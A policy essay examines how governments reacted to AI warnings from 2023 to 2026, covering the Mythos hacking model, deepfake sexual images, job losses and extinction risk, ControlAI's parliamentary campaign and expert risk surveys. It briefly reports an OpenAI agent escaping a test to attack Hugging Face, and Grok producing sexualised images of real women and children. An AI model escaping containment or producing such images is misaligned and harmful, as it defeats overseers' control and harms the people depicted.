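Timing could also have affected the answers. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that the survey opened on 30 April, soon after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. It closed on 15 July, just before news broke that an OpenAI agent had escaped a test and attacked another company. Respondents might well give higher estimates now. If one incident did change their estimates, that would suggest the originals were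 not very firm, since they were supposed to cover the next 24 years.

### Everyday harms or extinction?

Advocates disagree about which dangers to mention first, and some fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants worried more about present harms throughout. However, the experiments tested only the effect of reading headlines, which takes a few seconds, and could not show what happens when a parliament has time for only one AI bill.

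Others think that warnings of extinction don't work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most groups.

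The authors suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but the test compared messages without examining why some were less compelling. It also only ranked the six themes, so the least compelling one might still persuade many people.

People who choose a message in a survey may also not go on to contact a politician. In the same project's focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message may therefore not put the most pressure on officials. Several of the authors work for organisations that want the public to demand rules on AI, so they had a reason to look for a persuasive theme, but not to favour messages about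 jobs over messages about extinction.

All these participants were members of the public. When Schiff and Schiff emailed legislators, messages about ethics did as well as those about economic competition, but none of the messages mentioned extinction.

### The word "extinction" in the British parliament

The nonprofit ControlAI campaigned with the message that did worst in the American test. It wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and it began contacting British politicians in late 2024. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez described the results in two articles.

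García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". People who judge AI by a few disappointing attempts will miss how quickly it is improving. One politician assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous, and so treated the risk as someone else's responsibility.

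ControlAI asked politicians to sign a public statement that mentioned the risk of extinction from AI. When it showed a draft to some members of parliament and staff, they all predicted that nobody would sign a statement that used the word "extinction". By February 2026, after 140 introductory briefings, more than 100 politicians had signed, according to García Martínez in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and the risk of looking foolish fell as the list grew.

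The prediction was wrong. Politicians may have been less afraid of the subject than their colleagues assumed, in which case a few early signatures could reveal support that already existed. Attitudes had also changed since the interviewee worried about looking like a doomsday prepper, because ChatGPT had been released and leading AI scientists had issued public warnings. The campaign doesn't provide enough evidence to separate these explanations.

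The wording also made signing easier, because a politician can defend such a signature without having a view on the probability of extinction. The statement accurately reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called for the world to make reducing the risk of human extinction from AI a priority, but it doesn't directly assert that AI could cause extinction. It then praises specialised AI, says that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules. García Martínez also relied on famous names in meetings, having found that politicians questioned the extinction risk when a campaigner raised it.

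This is an advocate's account of her own work, and there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many politicians would have signed a statement about jobs or fraud after the same briefing. Politicians who accepted an invitation to discuss AI were also probably more interested in the subject than those who ignored it.

### How unusual was the campaign?

The fullest evaluation of ControlAI's campaign, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, is not independent. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose all this and conclude that the campaign was among the fastest and cheapest in recent British politics. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, including 32 from members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time staff had won over nearly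 half of the politicians they met who had not already signed.

The evaluators' comparison somewhat favours ControlAI, because it counts members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures, while some of the other campaigns recruited only MPs. About 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs, or 7 per cent of the House of Commons. The next table compares the campaigns on MPs alone, using the evaluators' figures.

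| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence and binding rules | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | about 5½ years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on leaving the European Union | 87 | about 12 months | about 87 |
| The Big Ask | A parliamentary motion for a climate law | 412 | 3½ years | about 118 |

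On this measure ControlAI was no faster than Zero Hour and much slower than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask. But ControlAI was warning about extinction, a subject new to most MPs, whereas 61 per cent of the public already wanted a European referendum when the People's Pledge began. The Big Ask had far more staff and asked for an easier commitment, although it helped to win a binding climate law. Given these differences, it is still impressive that ControlAI matched Zero Hour, an established climate campaign.

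Supporters also had more than one reason to sign. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in parliament. Berger called superintelligence an existential threat, but also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI. She said success would include both official recognition of the threat and serious investment in Britain's own systems. An MP who mainly wants British AI companies to grow and one who mainly fears extinction could sign the same statement and later disagree about a law.

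Most of the signatures came from politicians who don't run government departments. Ministers run those departments and have the most power to act on the warning, but they were the least likely to have heard it from ControlAI. They heard mainly from the industry. The evaluators counted at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and AI companies or their supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and ControlAI chose to concentrate its campaign on parliament.

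## Warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

Experts have warned about several dangers from AI, and the same governments have had to respond to them all within a few years. Three of the warnings were about capability trends, with AI getting better at hacking, at faking sexual images of real people, and at office work. The fourth was that AI could end humanity. Comparing the responses holds the technology constant, although the victims and the people who would bear the cost differ from one warning to the next.

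### Hacking before 2026

In February 2018, 26 researchers predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more common within about five years. Officials largely agreed. In August 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, opened a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, with nearly $30 million in prizes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in January 2024 that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of attacks over the next two years. Two months later the US Treasury published a report on the danger to banks.

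In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order that made companies report their largest training runs. No federal rule required developers to tell officials what a new model could do, so officials depended on companies to volunteer the information.

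### The bank meeting of 7 April 2026

The government was also in a dispute with one of those companies, Anthropic. On 2 March the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ended his department's use of all Anthropic products, as Salcedo reported in *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says* (2026). Trump had ordered the whole government to stop using the company's products after it refused to allow unconditional military use of its models, according to AFP's *US Treasury says stopping use of Anthropic's tech* (2026).

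Five weeks later, Bessent acted on a warning from the same company. Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. It gave only about 40 companies access, so that they could repair their software before similar models spread. On 7 April Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury and told them to protect their systems. Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

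The quick response was partly due to preparation and luck. Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the release, and most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The main protection at that point was Anthropic's own decision to hold the model back. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the company had agreed to do so "until our officials have figured everything out".

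Canadian officials met with the country's banks that Friday. The following week, Mythos dominated the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank, where most officials had expected to discuss war and debt. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* describes European regulators who felt uninformed because most of them couldn't test the model. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that regulating too early might miss the target and distort the technology, but that waiting too long might let things "get out of control".

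### What bank regulators did next

US bank regulators had powers over the banks, but their guidance on checking the models banks rely on did not cover generative AI or AI agents. Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in a speech on 1 May that regulators had recently amended the guidance to make this clear. She asked whether their existing guidance was "fit for the future".

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, then paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*, 2026). Banks suddenly had many more flaws to repair, and the pause was meant to free up the staff who repair them, who are often the same people who answer examiners' questions. In July the agencies also addressed the security of their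 own files, which would be valuable to a thief because they describe the banks' weaknesses. They promised to tell a bank within 72 hours of discovering a serious leak of its confidential information, according to a Federal Reserve statement (2026).

Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, thought this was far too little. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June, she complained that the Treasury had only held a meeting and asked for access to Mythos, while the administration was weakening supervision. The federal cybersecurity agency had lost almost a third of its staff, and the Federal Reserve planned to cut its bank supervisors by 30 per cent. Warren opposes the administration, and the cuts predate Mythos, but officials who believed the warning had good reason to reconsider them.

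Her letter also attacked a proposed rule that would let examiners act on a weakness only if it was "likely" to do a bank material harm. A one-in-four chance of losing $10 billion would justify an expensive repair, but the loss isn't likely in the ordinary sense. Under such a rule, examiners would consider how probable a danger is but not how large.

### An order that changed little

For a few weeks after Mythos, the White House considered going much further. Hassett suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The draft order was far milder. It directed agencies to strengthen the security of their own computers and invited developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 90 days before release. It expressly ruled out compulsory licences.

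Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) attributes the cancellation mainly to a call that morning from David Sacks, an investor and Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing and help China catch up. Semafor also named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who persuaded the White House to cancel, but reported that OpenAI had supported the order. These accounts all rest on anonymous sources. Trump publicly said that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

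Trump signed a version of the order twelve days later, on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The notable difference was that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, concluded that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach, since most leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models.

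The order gave agencies 60 days to design the review, and they met the deadline of 1 August. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It is reasonable to keep the tests secret, because a developer or a spy could exploit them. Keeping the basic procedure secret is harder to defend, because outsiders then can't tell whether the review is substantive or symbolic.

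By then, AI models had begun breaking into real systems without a hacker directing them. In July, an OpenAI test led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the test "reckless" and sent OpenAI 16 questions (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026). The 2018 warning was about criminals and spies using AI as a tool, but officials now also had to consider attacks that nobody had intended.

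### Fake sexual images

In December 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos with freely available software. In July 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in *Deep Fakes* that such tools would spread, and that people would use them to humiliate and blackmail private individuals. Deeptrace, a company that tracked deepfake videos, counted 7,964 online in December 2018 and 14,678 in 2019. It found that 96 per cent were pornographic.

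Virginia responded within a year of Chesney and Citron's paper by extending its law on sharing intimate images to cover fakes, effective July 2019. Congress concentrated on a different danger, and in December 2019 it ordered a report on foreign governments' use of fake videos. Propaganda was a legitimate concern, but officials were preparing for a rarer use of the technology while fake intimate images, the more common use, went largely unaddressed.

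That changed once lawmakers could meet the victims. In October 2023 teenage girls in New Jersey and Texas discovered that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. In January 2024 one fake image of the singer Taylor Swift drew about 47 million views before the social network X removed it. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act that June, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

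Civil liberties groups had a serious argument against the law. They feared that a platform with 48 hours to decide would delete lawful posts rather than risk a penalty, and that powerful people would use the removal system against critics. Most of the companies that would have to comply didn't fight the bill, which required them to remove images that few of them wanted to host. Meta, TikTok and Snap supported it.

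Around the start of 2026, people on X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The 2025 American law already made it a crime to publish such images, but platforms' duty to remove them did not begin until May 2026. The law does little about the companies that supply the tools. In January the US Senate passed a bill to let victims sue. Britain brought a ban on creating the images into force in February, eight months after Parliament had approved it.

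### Jobs

Warnings that AI would replace workers are older, and officials have changed their minds about them several times. In September 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. In December 2016 President Obama's economists cited estimates from 9 to 47 per cent and recommended more training and stronger unemployment insurance. Three months later the evidence had hardly changed, but President Trump's Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said the danger was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our radar screen".

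By September 2023, ten years after Frey and Osborne's paper, American employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls. The paper had estimated how many jobs machines could technically do, not how many people would lose work, so this growth didn't refute it. But the growth made later warnings easier to doubt, and those warnings were also easy to mistake for predictions of job losses. In March 2023, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate work equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs worldwide, and many readers took this as a forecast of unemployment.

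In May 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. Officials can check this forecast against monthly figures, but the early evidence was mixed. Stanford researchers found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other groups since late 2022, but a study from Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption across the whole labour market.

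Both findings can be true. If, for example, young people in exposed occupations make up 2 per cent of the workforce, a 13 per cent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about a quarter of 1 per cent, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide. An official who watches only the national unemployment rate would learn about the problem late.

By the end of 2025 some senior officials had partly accepted the warning. Hassett said there might be a "quiet time in the labor market" because AI was making existing staff so productive that firms didn't need new graduates. Bailey said that AI would probably displace workers as the Industrial Revolution had, and called for training. Governments mostly paid for training, which helps people whose jobs are changing but doesn't replace the wages of those whose jobs have gone. In August 2025 the US Labor Department encouraged states to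 spend existing training grants on teaching people to use AI, and in January 2026 Britain expanded a training programme meant to reach 10 million workers by 2030.

Officials have also struggled to measure how many layoffs AI causes. Since March 2025 New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason. Almost a year later, none of about 160 companies had ticked it. AI may have caused none of those layoffs, or companies may have left the box blank because they had little to gain from ticking it.

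### The extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said the alarm bells were "deafening" and loudest from the developers. He told governments to take the warnings seriously and supported the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

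The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models. Sunak accepted that the danger was possible, but said days before the summit that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". President Biden went further on 30 October with an executive order requiring companies to report large training runs.

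Measured from the statement, Biden's order was the fastest federal response to any of the four warnings:

| Warning | First specific warning | First funded or binding measure | Response lag | Later measure and its lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | February 2018 | DARPA contest, August 2023 | 5 years 6 months | Trump's order, June 2026: 8 years 4 months |
| Fake sexual images | July 2018 | Virginia's law, July 2019 | 1 year | Federal law, May 2025: 6 years 10 months |
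| Jobs | September 2013 | US training grants, August 2025 | 11 years 11 months | British training programme, January 2026: 12 years 4 months |
| Extinction | May 2023 | Biden's order, October 2023 | 5 months | California's law, September 2025: 2 years 4 months |

The lag in the last row depends heavily on the starting date. It would be 9 years and 3 months if counted from July 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger at length in *Superintelligence*. The measures also differ in how much of the danger they address. Virginia's law prohibited the harm, whereas Biden's order only gave officials information about models that might cause it.

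### The turn to competitiveness

The quick response to the extinction statement didn't last. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. At the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security.

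Much of the American change was due to a new president, but competition also contributed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that nearly matched the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Officials who had discussed AI as a shared danger in 2023 now discussed it as a race, although nothing had happened in the meantime to show that the scientists' warning was wrong.

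American states kept passing AI safety laws. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024 but signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California applies the law will matter well beyond the state. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first in any state to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

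Meanwhile, the federal government was trying to limit state regulation of AI. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported that the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Musk's AI company against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. A draft bill in Congress would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws.

### September to December 2026

The summer's incidents brought the warnings about hacking and extinction together. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. Within days, Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and John Thune, the Republican leader, were working on a bipartisan bill. People familiar with the talks told Semafor that the resignation was their main motive, according to LaCasse. The senators considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand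 proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Many groups wanted Congress to keep the first of those powers and drop the second. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that advanced AI posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". It asked for binding standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of state law. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan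 moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). By 29 September, the main talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

On 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). On 29 September, the day the stalled talks became public, he signed a voluntary accord with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Vance said that the administration preferred working with companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House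 unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that started on a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026). These remarks are largely consistent, because Trump had come to accept that companies should take precautions but still didn't want the law to require them.

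On 3 December, the companies made the accord more definite by agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and, by the end of January, to write standards for their internal controls and set up independent review committees. The Chinese technology site IT之家 pointed out in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody had yet fully defined the "key areas" those controls should monitor. Auditors can't do much with a standard that doesn't specify what to look for. The agreement also isn't legally binding, so the companies would face few consequences for missing a deadline.

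Congress now had stronger options. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The toughest, the SAFE AI Act, was the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If a dangerous capability doubled every six months, it would grow eightfold in that time.

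Other governments' language also became stronger. On 23 November, Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). That month Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Neither the speech nor the essay is binding. Guterres had made a similar call in 2023, and governments had still not created the agency he supported then.

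### How likely did experts think these harms were?

Officials wanting to rank these dangers could turn to Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as before, and again if they took practical, cost-effective precautions:

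| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, carrying on as before | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a 10 per cent or greater chance of catastrophe without new precautions. Adding these figures together would be wrong because the combined chance depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if they were independent and 10 per cent if they all described the same event. Saeri and colleagues expected the risks to overlap and did not estimate the combined chance.

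"Catastrophe" also covers much smaller harms here than in the extinction statement. Either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted, and $100 billion is little more than a day's output for the US economy. The financial crisis of 2008 cost Americans about 130 times as much. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at roughly 800 million deaths, probability estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. The experts also rated only risks in their own fields, and people who study a danger for a living may overestimate it.

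Decision-makers can still use these figures. Precautions cut the estimated chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points. If such a catastrophe caused only $100 billion in losses, that reduction would be worth $9 billion on average, probably far more than the measures Trump ordered in June will cost. Even if the estimate were several times too high, it would justify substantial spending.

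Experts also judged that AI developers and governments bore the most responsibility for these dangers, while users and the public were most exposed to them. A developer that delays a model to make it safer loses sales to its rivals, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Saeri and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary action will be enough, which is a problem for an accord based on self-policing.

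### Why the answers differed

The most popular explanation for the response to Mythos is that it gave officials a concrete demonstration, and this fits the first few days well. American, Canadian and European officials had different laws and relations with Anthropic, but all turned to the same subject within about a week, which eight years of general warnings had not made them do. The fake images of schoolgirls and Taylor Swift had a similar effect on Congress, while no single event has drawn similar attention to jobs. However, the extinction statement drew a quick response although no AI had come close to killing everyone. ChatGPT may have substituted for a demonstration by letting officials see how fast the technology was improving. Demonstrations also seem to affect what officials pay attention to more than what they then do. After seeing Mythos find flaws in the world's most important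 software, the White House adopted a review that companies could decline.

Existing regulators helped officials respond quickly. Bessent and Powell could summon the bank chiefs because their agencies already supervised the banks, and Congress could leave enforcement of the Take It Down Act against platforms to the Federal Trade Commission. Nobody had equivalent authority over AI developers, which may be why officials negotiated with them instead. But regulators also need rules that cover the technology, and the bank supervisors' guidance on models did not cover generative AI.

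Industry lobbying is most convincing as an explanation for the events of 21 May, when the White House dropped a finished order within hours of a telephone call. According to Tech Policy Press, a faction that had been losing the internal argument for five weeks won it overnight. The order returned twelve days later almost unchanged, so the visible effects of the lobbying were a short delay and a review period shortened by 60 days. Lobbying may have had a larger effect earlier, by keeping compulsory testing out of the draft. The industry was also divided. OpenAI backed the order and by September was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. In the 2026 elections, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president opposed candidates who favoured strict AI laws, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

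Trump said he cancelled the ceremony because of rivalry with China. That rivalry probably helps to explain why he resisted rules on developing AI but signed a law on fake images, which didn't slow American research. But it can't explain changes over a few weeks, because it was just as intense on 2 June as on 21 May, and in late September as on the day of the "hoax" remark. Not all of Trump's supporters accepted the argument. More than 60 of them, led by his former adviser Steve Bannon, had asked for compulsory testing, and Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, found that much of his movement favoured regulation.

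Some officials distrusted the people giving the warnings. In October 2025 Sacks called Anthropic's advocacy of safety "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as the law firm Jones Walker recalled. The suspicion was reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it. But the Treasury took Anthropic's warning seriously five weeks after publicly breaking with the company. Officials could check this warning, unlike a forecast of extinction, because software companies could see whether the flaws Mythos reported were real. Doubts about motives therefore seem to matter most when a claim is hard to test.

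### What the order of events can show

The dates rule out some explanations for these decisions. The Treasury dropped Anthropic's products before officials met to discuss Mythos, and for a different reason, so it was not making a judgement about the model. Britain announced £100 million for work on safe AI in April 2023, five weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement can't have prompted that spending. The statement may have influenced the summit, but Sunak's government was already interested in AI safety.

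Dates are much weaker evidence that one event caused another. The September accord followed the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's appeal for legislation and the collapse of the Senate talks. It also came five weeks before the midterm elections, when voters were angry about data centres. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* noted that calls for tighter rules were growing. Any one of these, or several together, could have persuaded Trump to act. The same applies to the Take It Down Act, which victims, technology companies and the president's wife all supported.

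The states offer a somewhat better comparison, because they faced the same technology and incidents as the federal government but had different leaders. California, New York and Illinois passed binding laws, while the federal government relied on promises. This suggests that binding rules were possible with the available evidence of danger and despite the industry's opposition. But all three states had Democratic governors, and none of them is responsible for competing with China, so the comparison can't show whether party or rivalry with China explains the difference.

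Internal White House documents would be more useful than a longer list of dates, because they might show whether officials removed compulsory testing from the order before or after companies objected, and what reasons they gave one another. More than two dozen advocates have asked the administration to publish the review framework it finished in August, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain it.
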